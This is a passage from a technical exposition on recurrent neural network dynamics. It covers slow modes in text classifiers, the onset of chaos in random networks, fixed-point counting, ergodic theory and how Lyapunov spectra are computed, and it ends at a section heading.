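Even when researchers can compute all the slow modes, they still have to explain what the modes do. *The geometry of integration in text classification RNNs* (Aitken, Ramasesh and colleagues, 2020) extends the earlier work on sentiment to more than two classes and examines how the number of slow modes depends on the task.

Researchers first trained networks on an artificial language that had one evidence word for each class and one neutral word. The correct label was the class with the most evidence. With three classes, more than 97 per cent of the variance in the network's states lay in two dimensions, where the states filled a triangle with one corner per class. These networks also had two slow modes. For N classes, up to 10, N − 1 dimensions held more than 95 per cent of the variance. N − 1 dimensions are enough because adding the same amount to every class's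 score doesn't change which score is highest. Networks that sorted news articles and encyclopedia entries into three or four classes followed the same rule.

The labels can change the attractor's dimension even when the text stays the same. A network that classifies Yelp reviews as positive or negative has a line attractor, while one that predicts a rating from one to five stars has a plane. One direction in the plane roughly represents sentiment and the other its intensity. Five unrelated classes would need four dimensions. When a text can have several labels at once, each label is a separate decision, so a network with N labels needs N dimensions instead of N − 1. Aitken and colleagues confirmed this in a network that detected two emotions, but only after balancing the dataset so that all four combinations were equally common.

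They could explain these dimensions without looking at the networks, by counting how often each word appeared in each class and calculating how many directions accounted for most of the variation in the counts. Researchers can use this calculation to estimate the number of slow modes before they search for fixed points. The estimate is only a guide, because a strong penalty on large weights can reduce the actual number and a weak one can increase it.

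Many slow modes are hard to interpret one by one. The sentiment network had a single slowest mode, but with N interchangeable classes, we expect N − 1 modes to have almost the same eigenvalue. If two eigenvalues are equal, any mixture of their eigenvectors is also an eigenvector, so the directions a computer returns are arbitrary. Ranking these modes by time constant therefore gives no information about the classes. The space they span is still well defined as long as all the other modes decay much faster, but researchers need another way to find meaningful directions within it. In Aitken and colleagues' networks, the readout vectors provided these directions because they pointed at the corners that represented the classes.

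A network can sometimes learn more tasks without needing more slow modes. In *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning*, a network received 20 noisy observations of a point on a plane and answered 24 yes-or-no questions at once, each about which side of a particular line the point lay on. The network formed a single two-dimensional sheet of fixed points, each with two eigenvalues near zero. It needed two slow modes rather than 24 because the point's two coordinates determine all the answers. Without noise in the input, the network didn't form the sheet, which agrees with the paper's theory that noise forces a network to learn how far the point is from each line.

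When the researchers instead cued a network on each trial to answer one of two questions, it formed a separate line attractor for each question, in different parts of state space. The paper argues that the number of line attractors grows exponentially with the number of variables. Suppose that each question is whether a sum over D variables is positive, where each variable can be added, subtracted or left out. The paper counts 3ᴰ line attractors, one for each question. This overcounts because one of the sums is empty and reversing every sign in a sum only swaps the answers. That still leaves (3ᴰ − 1)/2 different sums, or 29,524 for ten variables.

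However, the experiment covered only two questions. Driscoll and colleagues' networks also performed one task at a time, yet they shared attractors between tasks. The paper allows for such cases, in which one task's solution forms part of another's. The number of mechanisms therefore depends on how many tasks there are, what they have in common, and whether the network must solve them together.

The number of slow modes a language model would need is hard to estimate. If predicting the next word were a choice among 50,000 unrelated classes, the N − 1 rule would require 49,999 dimensions, far more than a model with 2,048 dimensions per token has. Words are related, so the true number must be smaller, but it could still be large. Aitken and colleagues also point out that a network can't model language or translate merely by accumulating evidence, although accumulation may be part of what it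 does. A Krylov method could find several hundred slow modes in a language model, but researchers would then have to work out which modes belong together, what each group stores and whether removing it changes the output as expected.

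## What does linearisation miss once a network is chaotic?

Sussillo and Barak's three-bit memory spends most of its time near fixed points, so even an incomplete list of those points explains a good deal of its behaviour. A chaotic network never settles, and it can have far too many fixed points to list. A network with random connections is the clearest test of what the Jacobian still describes correctly, because mathematicians can calculate its eigenvalues, fixed points and long-run motion separately and then compare them.

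### A random network and its eigenvalue disc

Haim Sompolinsky, Andrea Crisanti and Hans-Jürgen Sommers introduced the usual example of a chaotic network in 1988. It is the standard continuous-time network without input, and each connection strength Wᵢⱼ is an independent random number with mean 0 and variance g²/N. Dividing by N keeps the total input to a unit about the same size as the network grows, so the gain g alone sets how strongly the units drive one another.

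At the zero state, the fixed point where every xᵢ is 0, every unit has slope 1, so the Jacobian is −I + W. For large N, the eigenvalues of a random matrix like W spread evenly over a disc of radius g centred on 0. Subtracting I shifts the disc one unit to the left, so the Jacobian's eigenvalues fill a disc centred on −1 whose rightmost point is g − 1.

If g is below 1, the whole disc lies in the region where modes decay, and the zero state is an attractor. When g is between about 0.71 and 1, some small deviations grow at first because W is non-normal, but they all eventually decay. When g passes 1, the edge of the disc crosses into the region where modes grow. At g = 1.2, about 4 per cent of the disc's area is in that region, so a network of 1,000 units has about 40 growing modes and 960 decaying ones.

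Linearisation correctly predicts where the behaviour changes. In the limit of infinitely many units, every trajectory goes to zero when g is below 1, and the motion is chaotic when g is above 1. In finite networks, the threshold is close to 1. Pazó (2024), in *Discontinuous transition to chaos in a canonical random neural network*, computed the eigenvalues for one network of 1,000 units and found that its zero state lost stability at g = 1.006.

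Instability in a finite network doesn't guarantee chaos. As Pazó lowered g towards the threshold, the activity became periodic before it died out. In *Complexity and dynamics of partially symmetric random neural networks*, Sherf, Tang and colleagues (2026) simulated 3,000 random networks of 700 units at g = 1.2, and 740 of them settled at a stable fixed point. The results below for large N are therefore least reliable close to g = 1.

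### How fast do nearby states separate?

The Jacobian at zero gives a growth rate of g − 1, the real part of its rightmost eigenvalue. The largest Lyapunov exponent, the corresponding measure of chaos, is the average rate at which nearby states separate along the trajectory. Just above the transition, it is about (g − 1)²/2. Pazó credits this result to the 1988 paper and a later one by Crisanti and Sompolinsky.

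| g | Growth rate at the zero state | Lyapunov exponent, approximately | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 0.01 | 0.00005 | 200 |
| 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.005 | 20 |
| 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 10 |

At g = 1.2, small deviations grow by a factor of e every 5 time units in the linear system at zero, but take about 50 to do so in the chaotic motion. An error of one part in a million would therefore take around 700 time units to become large, rather than the 70 expected from the linear system. Closer to the transition, the linear rate is too high by a larger factor, even though both rates shrink to zero.

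The discrepancy arises because the growing activity reduces the units' slopes. At a state other than zero, the eigenvalues still lie roughly in a disc centred on −1, but its radius is g times the root mean square of the slopes. For small x, the slope of tanh is about 1 − x². Just above the transition, the average of x² over the units is about g − 1, so the radius is about

g × [1 − (g − 1)]

Writing g as 1 + ε turns this into (1 + ε)(1 − ε) = 1 − ε². The increase from stronger connections and the decrease from saturation cancel to first order, so whether nearby states separate depends on terms of order (g − 1)². This rough calculation omits other terms of the same order, so it can't give the factor of one half, but it shows why the exponent is quadratic in g − 1 while the eigenvalue at zero is linear.

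The gap is also large when connections are strong. According to Wainrib and Touboul (2013), in *Topological and Dynamical Complexity of Random Neural Networks*, the Lyapunov exponent grows only as the logarithm of g, while the growth rate at zero grows in proportion to g.

### Counting the fixed points

The other fixed points may be a better guide to the chaotic dynamics than the zero state. Wainrib and Touboul argued that the number of fixed points increases enormously at the value of g where chaos begins, and that this increase might cause the chaos. In their picture, the state wanders among a huge number of saddles, and small differences determine which way it leaves each one.

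They measured the explosion by the topological complexity c, defined so that the expected number of fixed points grows as exp(cN). They calculated it with the Kac–Rice formula, which is easiest to follow with a single variable. A random function f has a zero near x if f(x) happens to be close to 0, and a steep function crosses 0 more often than a flat one that stays near 0 over long stretches. The density of zeros is therefore the probability density of f(x) at 0 times the average steepness given that f(x) = 0. With N variables, the absolute value of the Jacobian's determinant replaces the steepness, and integrating the density over all states gives the expected number of fixed points.

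The determinant is hard to average because every state has different slopes. Wainrib and Touboul avoided this by noting that, just above g = 1, all the fixed points lie close to zero. They replaced the Jacobian at each point with the one at the zero state, whose eigenvalue disc they knew, and obtained

c ≈ ln g + ½ (1/g² − 1) ≈ (g − 1)²

This matched their formula for the Lyapunov exponent, and they conjectured a deep connection between the two quantities. The match is exact partly because they measured the growth of the squared deviation, which doubles the exponent. With the usual definition, c would be twice the Lyapunov exponent. To support the conjecture, they also simulated a particle moving in two dimensions among randomly placed hills, and its Lyapunov exponent rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of hills. The simulation shows that unstable points can make motion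 chaotic, but a particle among hills is a very different system from a network of thousands of units.

The count itself turned out to be wrong. Stubenrauch, Keup and colleagues (2023), in *The Distribution of Unstable Fixed Points in Chaotic Neural Networks*, calculated the average determinant with the correct slopes at each state, for any g above the transition. Without input, they found

c ≈ (16/81)(g − 1)³ just above g = 1

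c → −1/π + ln[1 + erf(√(1/π)) e^(1/π)] ≈ 0.264 for large g

where erf is the error function from statistics. The earlier calculation probably failed because slopes that differ only slightly from 1 can change a determinant of N variables by a factor that is exponential in N. As the disc calculation above suggests, the change in the slopes affects the radius by about g − 1, the same amount as the increase in g. The effect on c is then of order (g − 1)², as large as the earlier estimate itself.

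The correction greatly reduces the estimated number of fixed points near the transition. For 10,000 units at g = 1.1, the old formula gives an exponent of about 100 and hence 10⁴³ fixed points, while the new one gives an exponent of about 2 and hence about 7 points. Both estimates ignore factors that grow more slowly than exponentially, but networks of the sizes researchers usually simulate should have only a few fixed points this close to onset. The correction also removes the main evidence for the conjecture, since a cubic and a quadratic can't be proportional. The mismatch is even clearer for strong connections, where c levels off at 0.264 while the Lyapunov exponent continues to rise.

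With strong connections, the number of fixed points is still huge. At c = 0.264, each additional unit multiplies the expected number by 1.3, so a network of 100 units is expected to have about 3 × 10¹¹. A few exceptional networks could inflate this average over random networks, so it is an upper limit on the typical number. Stubenrauch and colleagues compared it with searches in individual networks and concluded that the limit is probably close to the typical number.

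In those searches, the researchers started a minimiser from between 1.5 and 10 billion random states for networks of 100 units, and kept the end points at which the speed was below 10⁻⁶. They estimated how many points remained from how often the search returned to one it had already found. When connections were strong, they still found only a small part of the total in a reasonable time. The points found early in a search were also not a representative sample, because the minimiser tended to find points closer to zero first. Anyone extrapolating from the first few hundred fixed points of a large network may therefore misjudge both their number and their typical location.

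### Does the trajectory pass near the fixed points?

The theory also gives the eigenvalues at the fixed points and the points' distance from zero. At each fixed point, the eigenvalues again fill a disc centred on −1, though not evenly. In the chaotic regime the disc's radius is always greater than 1, so in large networks every fixed point is unstable, although most modes at each point still decay.

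A state's squared distance from zero is a sum of N terms, so for large N its random variations are small compared with its size. As a result, nearly all the fixed points lie in a thin spherical shell, and the trajectory stays in a thin shell for the same reason. Stubenrauch and colleagues found that the fixed points' shell is always inside the trajectory's shell and that the overlap between them vanishes as N grows. In the limit of strong connections, the calculated radii are about 0.62 g√N for the fixed points and 0.85 g√N for the trajectory. The state therefore never comes close to any fixed point.

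The state of a chaotic network does not seem to wander from saddle to saddle. To test whether it does, Stubenrauch and colleagues ran a network of 100 units at g = 5 and found the nearest known fixed point x* at every moment. They compared the true velocity f(x) with the linear prediction J(x − x*), where J is the Jacobian at x*. The average correlation between the two vectors was about 0.5.

A correlation of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees between the predicted and actual directions of motion. Two random directions in 100 dimensions typically have a correlation of about 0.1 in absolute value, so the nearest fixed point carries information about the motion. But a simulation whose initial direction was wrong by 60 degrees would soon be useless, and the correlation doesn't measure errors in speed.

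The true correlation may be somewhat higher, because the search for fixed points at g = 5 without input was far from complete, and the nearest known fixed point was probably often not the nearest one that exists. Measuring the size of this effect would require a much more complete list of fixed points.

Moving the point of expansion directly towards or away from zero barely changed the prediction, but rotating it by even a moderate angle quickly made the prediction worse. The gap between the shells therefore causes little of the error, most of which comes from the difference in direction. The trajectory also passed closer to fixed points than random states with the same statistics did, which suggests that the fixed points attract it somewhat.

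An unstable fixed point can attract the state at first because a typical deviation from it mixes all N modes. The eigenvalues average about −1, so the decaying modes, which are the majority, dominate initially. A randomly placed nearby state therefore almost always starts by moving towards the fixed point. For 100 units at g = 5, fewer than 1 per cent of such states start by moving away, according to the formula in the supplement. Later, the few growing modes dominate, and the state moves away. The linear prediction was therefore better while the trajectory approached a point than while it left.

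Stubenrauch and colleagues propose describing the chaotic motion by the sequence of fixed points nearest to the state over time. This keeps part of the idea that the state wanders among fixed points, although it only passes them at a distance. They did not show that the sequence predicts what the network does next. With 10¹¹ possible fixed points, the description would also be hard to use unless the trajectory passes near only a small fraction of them.

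Fixed points alone may not be enough to describe a chaotic attractor. Yang, La Camera and Mongillo (2025), in *On the relationship between equilibria and dynamics in large, random neuronal networks*, found that the fixed points of a chaotic random network are strongly correlated with one another and occupy only a small region of state space. Even a complete list of them would therefore cover only a limited range of states.

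In *Non-reciprocal interactions and high-dimensional chaos*, Fournier, Pacco and colleagues (2025) compared fixed points and motion in a simpler model that they could solve almost completely. Each unit receives a random quadratic function of the state, and a pull towards zero that strengthens with distance keeps the activity bounded. A uniform coupling between all units favours states with nonzero average activity. When this coupling is strong, the state settles at a stable fixed point, whose Jacobian correctly predicts where chaos begins as the coupling weakens. In the chaotic regime there are exponentially many fixed points, all of them unstable, and the mean squared speed of the trajectory stays above zero.

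In this model, even a complete list of the fixed points would not be enough to read off the average activity of the chaotic motion, let alone its details. For the parameters in the paper's main example, exponentially many fixed points with nonzero average activity appear once the uniform coupling exceeds about 1.51, but the average activity of the chaotic motion stays at zero until the coupling reaches about 1.72. Even where both averages are nonzero, the trajectory's average differs from that of typical fixed points at the same distance from zero.

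### Many fixed points without chaos, and chaos beside a stable point

In the random network without input, the number of fixed points explodes at the same value of g at which chaos begins, but a constant input can separate the two transitions. Stubenrauch and colleagues gave each unit its own random input, constant in time. Weak inputs raised the g needed for each transition by about the same amount. With stronger inputs, the network had exponentially many fixed points over a range of g in which it was not chaotic. Finding thousands of fixed points in a driven network is therefore not evidence that the network is chaotic.

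The opposite case is more dangerous for an analysis that looks only at the zero state. Pazó replaced tanh in the random network with

φ(x) = tanh x + ε tanh³ x

The slope of this function at zero is 1 for every ε, so the Jacobian at the zero state is still −I + W and the state still loses stability at g = 1. However, ε changes the slope away from zero. With ε = 1, the slope rises to 4/3 when tanh x is about 0.58, then falls as the unit saturates. A moderately active unit therefore passes on small changes more strongly than a silent one, and large enough activity can sustain itself even when small deviations from zero die out.

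When ε is above 1/3, chaos appears suddenly at a value of g below 1, and the Lyapunov exponent starts at a positive value instead of rising from zero. For ε = 1, a large network has a chaotic attractor from g ≈ 0.866 onwards, while the zero state stays stable until g = 1. At g = 0.9, every eigenvalue of the linearisation at the zero state has a real part of −0.1 or less, so small deviations decay. The same network can still be chaotic if it starts from a larger deviation.

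Pazó located the boundary between the two outcomes in a network of 4,000 units at g = 0.92. He let the network run in its chaotic state, then multiplied all the units' deviations from their average by the same factor and let it continue. With a factor slightly above 0.48, the network returned to chaos, and with one slightly below, it fell silent. Near the boundary, trajectories on both sides first lingered at an intermediate, unstable chaotic state, which lies between the two attractors like a saddle but keeps moving.

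A thorough search for fixed points away from zero could find signs that something happens at larger activity, but it would not prove that the network is chaotic. In the large-network theory for ε = 1, unstable fixed points appear at g ≈ 0.8655, just before chaos does at g ≈ 0.8662, so in the narrow range between these values the points exist without chaos. The direct test is to start the network from deviations of different sizes and see whether it settles.

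### When connections are partly symmetric

In the original random network, the connection from unit i to unit j is unrelated to the one from j to i. Brain circuits have more two-way connections than this would produce. Sherf and colleagues therefore introduced a correlation τ between the two connections in each pair of units. It ranges from −1 (equal and opposite) through 0 (independent) to 1 (equal).

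The correlation τ turns the eigenvalue disc into an ellipse with half-width g(1 + τ) along the real axis and half-height g(1 − τ) along the imaginary axis. The zero state therefore loses stability when g(1 + τ) passes 1, which happens at g ≈ 0.67 for τ = 0.5 and at g = 2 for τ = −0.5. Positive correlation also flattens the ellipse, which brings the growing modes closer to the real axis and slows their oscillations.

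To compare networks equally far past this threshold, Sherf and colleagues held g(1 + τ) at 1.4 and simulated 200 networks of 2,000 units for each value of the correlation τ. The growth rate at the zero state is then always about 0.4, but the Lyapunov exponent varied considerably. It was highest at a τ of about −0.7, fell as τ increased towards 1, and dropped sharply as τ decreased below −0.7.

The drop at strongly negative τ comes from saturation. To keep g(1 + τ) fixed, g must grow as τ approaches −1, and it reaches 14 at τ = −0.9. Such strong connections saturate many units, so the Jacobian along the trajectory approaches −I and small deviations tend to shrink. An analysis at the zero state misses this because no unit is saturated there.

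Sherf and colleagues also calculated the topological complexity and concluded that negative correlations increase the number of fixed points while positive ones reduce it. They used the Jacobian at zero in place of the Jacobians at the fixed points, as Wainrib and Touboul did, and at τ = 0 their formula reduces to the estimate that Stubenrauch and colleagues corrected. Its values are therefore doubtful, and Sherf and colleagues say that the formula does not describe positive τ. Even if the trend is right, the complexity keeps rising as τ decreases below −0.7 while the Lyapunov exponent falls, so more fixed points need not mean stronger chaos.

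At τ = 1, chaos is impossible because the network has an energy that decreases along every trajectory. Sherf and colleagues found that 2,960 of 3,000 such networks reached a fixed point within the time allowed. In *Chaos in high-dimensional dynamical systems with tunable non-reciprocity*, Fournier and Urbani (2026) concluded that any departure from full symmetry is enough to restore chaos, at least in very large networks. They studied the range from independent to equal connections, using solvable models and simulations of the random network with up to 10,000 units.

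In Fournier and Urbani's simulations at g = 1.5, adding symmetry first increased the Lyapunov exponent and then reduced it. Sherf and colleagues found a steady decrease over the same range of τ, but the two experiments held different quantities constant. At a fixed g, more symmetry lowers the threshold for instability, so the network ends up further beyond it, which initially strengthens the chaos. When Fournier and Urbani kept the distance from the threshold constant, the Lyapunov exponent only decreased.

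A nearly symmetric network can also look as though it is settling when it isn't. Fournier and Urbani found that the time it takes to reach its steady chaotic motion grows as (1 − τ)^(−3/2), while the mean squared speed it finally reaches shrinks as (1 − τ)^(5/2). These formulas give a time 1,000 times longer at τ = 0.99 than at τ = 0, and a mean squared speed 100,000 times smaller. States on such an attractor could pass a loose cutoff for slow points even though the network is chaotic. Lowering the cutoff for q would help to exclude them, but the only way to see that the motion never stops is to follow it for longer.

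### What gates change

Many trained networks have gates, which the random network lacks. Two simple kinds of gate affect the linear picture in different ways.

An update gate multiplies a unit's whole velocity by a number between 0 and 1. In continuous time, unit i then obeys

dxᵢ/dt = zᵢ [−xᵢ + Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ tanh(xⱼ)]

where the gate zᵢ may depend on the state. As long as no gate closes completely, the velocity is zero at exactly the same states as before, so the number and location of the fixed points don't change. The speed of the motion does. If every gate stays half open, the network runs at half speed, and both the eigenvalues at every fixed point and the Lyapunov exponent are halved. Two networks can therefore have identical fixed points and different Lyapunov exponents, which is another reason why a count of fixed points can't determine how chaotic a network is. Gates that are nearly closed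 add slow modes, because they multiply some rows of the Jacobian by a number close to 0.

An output gate instead multiplies the activity a unit sends to the others, replacing tanh(xⱼ) with rⱼ tanh(xⱼ). If every gate is half open at the zero state and depends on a random combination of the other units' activities, the Jacobian at zero is −I + W/2. Its eigenvalues fill a disc of radius g/2, so the zero state stays stable until g = 2.

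Once the network is active, some gates open and others close. If the gates respond very sharply, about half are fully open and half are closed at any moment. The average of rⱼ² is then 1/2, compared with 1/4 when all the gates are half open, so the same activity produces twice the input variance and the effective gain is g/√2 instead of g/2. Large activity might therefore sustain itself from g ≈ 1.4, well before the zero state becomes unstable. As in Pazó's model, the connections become more effective once the network is active, although this estimate doesn't prove that the activity would be chaotic.

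Kamesh Krishnamurthy, Tankut Can and David Schwab analysed random gated networks in *Theory of gating in recurrent neural networks* (2022). Pazó cites their work as an earlier example of a discontinuous transition to chaos, and Stubenrauch and colleagues cite it as another case in which exponentially many fixed points need not come with chaos. So a gated network may be chaotic at larger activity even if its zero state is stable, and it need not be chaotic even if it has many unstable fixed points.

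## What can be measured when no fixed point represents the motion?

Nobody can predict the state of a chaotic network far ahead, but its averages over a long run can still be stable and reproducible. Ergodic theory is the mathematical study of such averages. *Ergodic theory of chaos and strange attractors* (Eckmann and Ruelle, 1985) argues that geometric methods had explained how chaos begins, but that systems further into chaos needed a new tool, ergodic theory. Young, in *Ergodic Theory of Attractors*, uses the average behaviour of typical orbits to describe systems too complex for anyone to know every orbit exactly.

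### Ergodic does not mean chaotic

Suppose we start many copies of a network in different states and run them all for one step. Every copy moves, but the share of copies in each region of state space may stay the same. A distribution of states with this property is an invariant measure, which Nonnenmacher, in a course outline on chaotic systems, describes as a probability distribution that is invariant under the dynamics. In symbols, a distribution μ is invariant under the step map F if

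μ(S) = μ(F⁻¹(S))

for every region S, where F⁻¹(S) is the set of states that F takes into S.

An invariant measure is ergodic if its states can't be divided into two sets of positive probability with no trajectories crossing between them. The average of any quantity along one long trajectory then equals its average over the distribution, for almost every starting state. In the three-bit memory, a distribution that puts half the copies at one stored memory and half at another is invariant but not ergodic, because each copy stays at its own memory forever, so no single run would reproduce the average over both.

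The simplest ergodic system is a single stable fixed point, so "ergodic" does not mean "chaotic", though people sometimes use it that way. The system's invariant measure puts all the probability on one state, and the long-run average of any quantity equals its value at that state.

A steady rotation is also ergodic if each step turns the state by an irrational fraction of a full circle. The state never returns exactly to where it started, and in the long run it spends a tenth of its time in any arc that covers a tenth of the circle. Two nearby states stay the same distance apart, so the Lyapunov exponent is zero. If each step is a quarter circle instead, each state visits only four points, so the uniform distribution over the circle is invariant but not ergodic.

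The rotation has no fixed point, but it is easy to analyse because its slope is 1 everywhere, so the same Jacobian describes every deviation at every time. Fixed-point analysis fails when a trajectory keeps moving through regions with different Jacobians, as it does in the standard network whenever units enter or leave saturation.

### A one-variable example

The map x → 4x(1 − x) keeps x between 0 and 1. Its fixed points are 0 and 3/4, and its slope, 4 − 8x, is 4 at the first and −2 at the second, so both are unstable. We can't infer from these slopes where an orbit spends its time, or even whether it is chaotic. If we replace the 4 with 3.83, the fixed points are still unstable, with slopes 3.83 and −1.83, but almost every orbit settles into a stable cycle of three values.

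With the 4 restored, almost every orbit is chaotic and visits the whole interval with the density

ρ(x) = 1 / (π √(x(1 − x)))

We can check that this density is invariant. Each value y has two predecessors, x and 1 − x, where x(1 − x) = y/4. The map's slope has absolute value 4√(1 − y) at both, so the map divides the density by this factor. The new density at y is therefore 2ρ(x) / (4√(1 − y)), which simplifies to ρ(y). Under this density, the orbit spends about 20 per cent of its time below 0.1 and another 20 per cent above 0.9, but only 6 per cent between 0.45 and 0.55.

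At each step, a small deviation grows or shrinks by the absolute value of the slope. The Lyapunov exponent is the average logarithm of this factor along the orbit, and ergodicity lets us compute it from the density instead:

λ = ∫ ρ(x) ln|4 − 8x| dx = ln 2 ≈ 0.69

Substituting x = sin²θ into the integral makes the density uniform in θ and the slope 4 cos 2θ. Since ln|cos 2θ| averages −ln 2, the integral equals ln 4 − ln 2 = ln 2. A typical deviation therefore doubles at each step on average, and an error of one part in a million becomes large after about 20 steps.

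The fixed point at 3/4 gives the same number, ln 2, but this agreement is special to this map, which has slope 2 or −2 everywhere when written in terms of θ. The fixed point at 0 gives ln 4, and the two points alone don't show which value is correct. At parameter value 3.83, the logarithm of the slope's magnitude at the upper fixed point is 0.60, while the exponent of the stable cycle is −0.37.

The map has many other invariant measures. The one that puts all the probability at x = 0 is ergodic with exponent ln 4, but an orbit follows it only if it lands exactly on 0. We therefore need a measure that describes typical starting states. For Axiom A attractors, Young credits Yakov Sinai, David Ruelle and Rufus Bowen with showing that all starting states in the basin, except a set of zero volume, lead to the same long-run distribution. For random tanh networks, Engelken and colleagues checked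 numerically that the exponents didn't depend on the starting state.

### Why the eigenvalues of separate Jacobians can't be averaged

With N variables, the slope at each step becomes a Jacobian A(h), and a small deviation after t steps is

δ(t) = A(h(t−1)) ⋯ A(h(1)) A(h(0)) δ(0)

The order of the matrices matters, so their eigenvalues don't generally multiply. In the earlier example of alternating inputs, the Jacobian switched between the matrix M, with rows (0.5, 2) and (0, 0.5), and its transpose Mᵀ. Two steps multiply some deviations by 4.49, so the exponent is ½ ln 4.49, or +0.75 per step. Averaging the logarithms of the eigenvalues, which are all 0.5, would give −0.69 per step and wrongly suggest rapid decay. Averaging the matrices also underestimates the exponent, giving 0.41, because the largest eigenvalue of their mean is 1.5.

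The exponent also depends on how long each matrix acts before the other takes over, even though both always act equally often:

| Steps before switching | Largest exponent per step |
|---|---|
| 1 | +0.75 |
| 2 | +0.35 |
| 5 | −0.09 |
| 10 | −0.32 |
| Never switches | −0.69 |

An average over separate Jacobians ignores their order, so it can't give the right answer in every row. But such an average does give the sum of all the exponents, because the determinant of a product doesn't depend on the order of the factors. The sum is the average logarithm of the absolute value of each Jacobian's determinant. In this example it is always −1.39, so when the largest exponent is 0.75, the other is −2.14.

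Valery Oseledets proved in the 1960s that the long-run growth rates nevertheless exist under weak conditions. *Exponential state estimation, entropy and Lyapunov exponents* (2016) states a basic version of his theorem. Write T for the product of the first t Jacobians. Suppose μ is an invariant measure and the average of ln‖A(h)‖ over it, counting only positive values, is finite. Then for almost every starting state, the matrix

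(TᵀT)^(1/(2t))

approaches a limit as t grows. The logarithms of that limit's eigenvalues are the Lyapunov exponents λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … ≥ λ_N, which together form the Lyapunov spectrum. A tanh network always meets the condition on ‖A(h)‖, because its slopes never exceed 1.

T turns a tiny sphere of deviations into an ellipsoid, and the exponents are the average growth rates of the ellipsoid's axes. Almost every deviation has some component along the fastest-growing axis, so it eventually grows at the rate λ₁. If μ is ergodic, the exponents are the same for almost every starting state.

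*Hyperbolic Dynamical Systems* (2008) adds that the exponents are constant along an orbit, but usually aren't defined for every starting state and can jump between neighboring ones. In the one-variable map, the exponent is undefined for an orbit that starts at x = 1/2, because the slope there is zero and zero has no logarithm. An orbit that starts exactly at 0 has exponent ln 4, while almost every orbit that starts nearby has exponent ln 2.

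At a fixed point, every Jacobian in the product is the same, so the Lyapunov exponents are the logarithms of the eigenvalues' moduli in discrete time, or the eigenvalues' real parts in continuous time. Lyapunov exponents therefore extend the fixed-point method. The analysis is still linear because the equation for δ is linear at every step, although the network's nonlinear motion determines which Jacobian comes next.

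Like any linear analysis, this one applies only to very small deviations. On a bounded attractor, two trajectories can't separate farther than the attractor's width. If we kept the initial deviation fixed and let the time go to infinity, the measured growth rate would be zero even for a chaotic network. The definition therefore takes the limit of infinitesimal initial deviation before the limit of infinite time.

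### Computing the whole spectrum

Multiplying all the Jacobians and then finding the ellipsoid's axes doesn't work on a computer, because the longest axis outgrows the shortest exponentially and rounding errors soon hide the shortest. In the alternating example, the ratio between the axes grows by a factor of e^2.89 per step, so a computer that keeps 16 digits loses the shorter axis after about 13 steps.

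The usual algorithm avoids this by repeatedly making the deviations perpendicular again. As Engelken and colleagues describe it, the steps are:

1. Run the network until it has reached its attractor.
2. Choose m perpendicular deviations of length 1 and store them as the columns of a matrix Q.
3. Advance the network by one step and multiply Q by the Jacobian at the current state.
4. After one or more steps, factor the result into a new matrix Q with perpendicular columns of length 1 and an upper triangular matrix R with positive diagonal entries. This is the QR decomposition.
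5. Add ln Rᵢᵢ to running total i and continue from step 3 with the new Q.
6. At the end, divide each total by the elapsed time to obtain the first m exponents.

R₁₁ is the factor by which the first deviation has stretched. R₂₂ is the factor for the second after removing its component along the first, so R₁₁R₂₂ is the factor by which the area they span has grown. In the long run, areas grow at the rate λ₁ + λ₂, three-dimensional volumes at λ₁ + λ₂ + λ₃, and so on, so each additional column gives one more exponent.

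Here is the alternating example, starting from the deviations (1, 0) and (0, 1):

| Step | Matrix | ln R₁₁ | ln R₂₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | M | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 2 | Mᵀ | 0.72 | −2.11 |
| 3 | M | 0.75 | −2.14 |
| 4 | Mᵀ | 0.75 | −2.14 |

The first two steps are slightly misleading because the columns of Q haven't yet turned towards the directions of fastest growth. Researchers therefore discard an initial period while Q settles, as they do for the network. In a real network the entries keep fluctuating because the Jacobians never repeat exactly.

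The QR decomposition that makes the columns perpendicular isn't needed at every step, but if the intervals between decompositions are too long, rounding errors flatten the most negative end of the Lyapunov spectrum. One decomposition per unit time constant was enough in Engelken and colleagues' typical simulations.

One of their settings used 1,000 units and a million steps. When Q has 1,000 columns, multiplying it by the Jacobian takes about 2 billion operations per step, so these multiplications alone would take more than five hours on a computer that performs 100 billion operations per second. Computing only the largest exponent requires one column and would take about 20 seconds. The researchers also checked the largest exponent without Jacobians, by simulating the network and tracking how a small perturbation grew.

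### Entropy rate and attractor dimension

The entropy rate, which also follows from the Lyapunov spectrum, measures how fast observing a chaotic system yields new information about its starting state. Two starting states may be too close for an instrument to distinguish, but as their trajectories separate, the instrument can eventually tell them apart, and the observer learns more about where the system began. For the map x → 4x(1 − x), the rate is ln 2 nats, or one bit, per step.

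Under certain conditions, the entropy rate equals the sum of the positive exponents:

H = Σ λᵢ, over all i with λᵢ > 0

Ruelle proved that the entropy rate never exceeds the sum of the positive Lyapunov exponents. It can be smaller. For an orbit that stays exactly on the unstable fixed point 0, the exponent is ln 4, but the state never changes, so observing it gives no new information and the entropy rate is zero. The condition for equality, given by Engelken and colleagues, is that the invariant measure has a smooth density along the unstable directions. This equality is called Pesin's identity, and *Full Lyapunov Spectra of Random Neural Networks, Part I* (2026) likewise treats the sum as the entropy rate only when the identity's hypotheses hold.

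The attractor dimension is an estimate of how many independent directions the long-run motion fills. James Kaplan and James Yorke's formula for it is

D = k + (λ₁ + … + λₖ) / |λₖ₊₁|

where k is the largest number of leading exponents whose sum isn't negative. For example, suppose a four-unit network has the exponents 0.5, 0, −0.8 and −3.7. The first two add up to 0.5 and the first three to −0.3, so k = 2 and D = 2 + 0.5/0.8, or about 2.6. Small two-dimensional areas grow on this attractor and small three-dimensional volumes shrink, so the dimension lies in between. The entropy rate is 0.5 per unit of time, or about 0.72 bits.

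The zero in this list is typical, because in continuous time with constant input, a bounded trajectory that doesn't converge to a fixed point has an exponent of zero for displacements along its own path. A stable cycle has one zero exponent and the rest are negative, so the formula gives it a dimension of 1.

Mathematicians have proved that D equals the attractor's true dimension for some low-dimensional systems, but not in general. *Notes on the Multiplicative Ergodic Theorem* (2017) credits François Ledrappier and Lai-Sang Young with an exact relation between dimension, exponents and entropy. That relation also requires the attractor's dimension along separate groups of directions, which the exponents alone don't provide.

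The estimate is still useful because measuring dimension directly is infeasible in large networks. Box counting, for example, covers an attractor with small boxes and records how the number of boxes needed grows as the boxes shrink. For a 50-dimensional attractor, halving the box width multiplies that number by 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵.

### What Engelken and colleagues found in random networks

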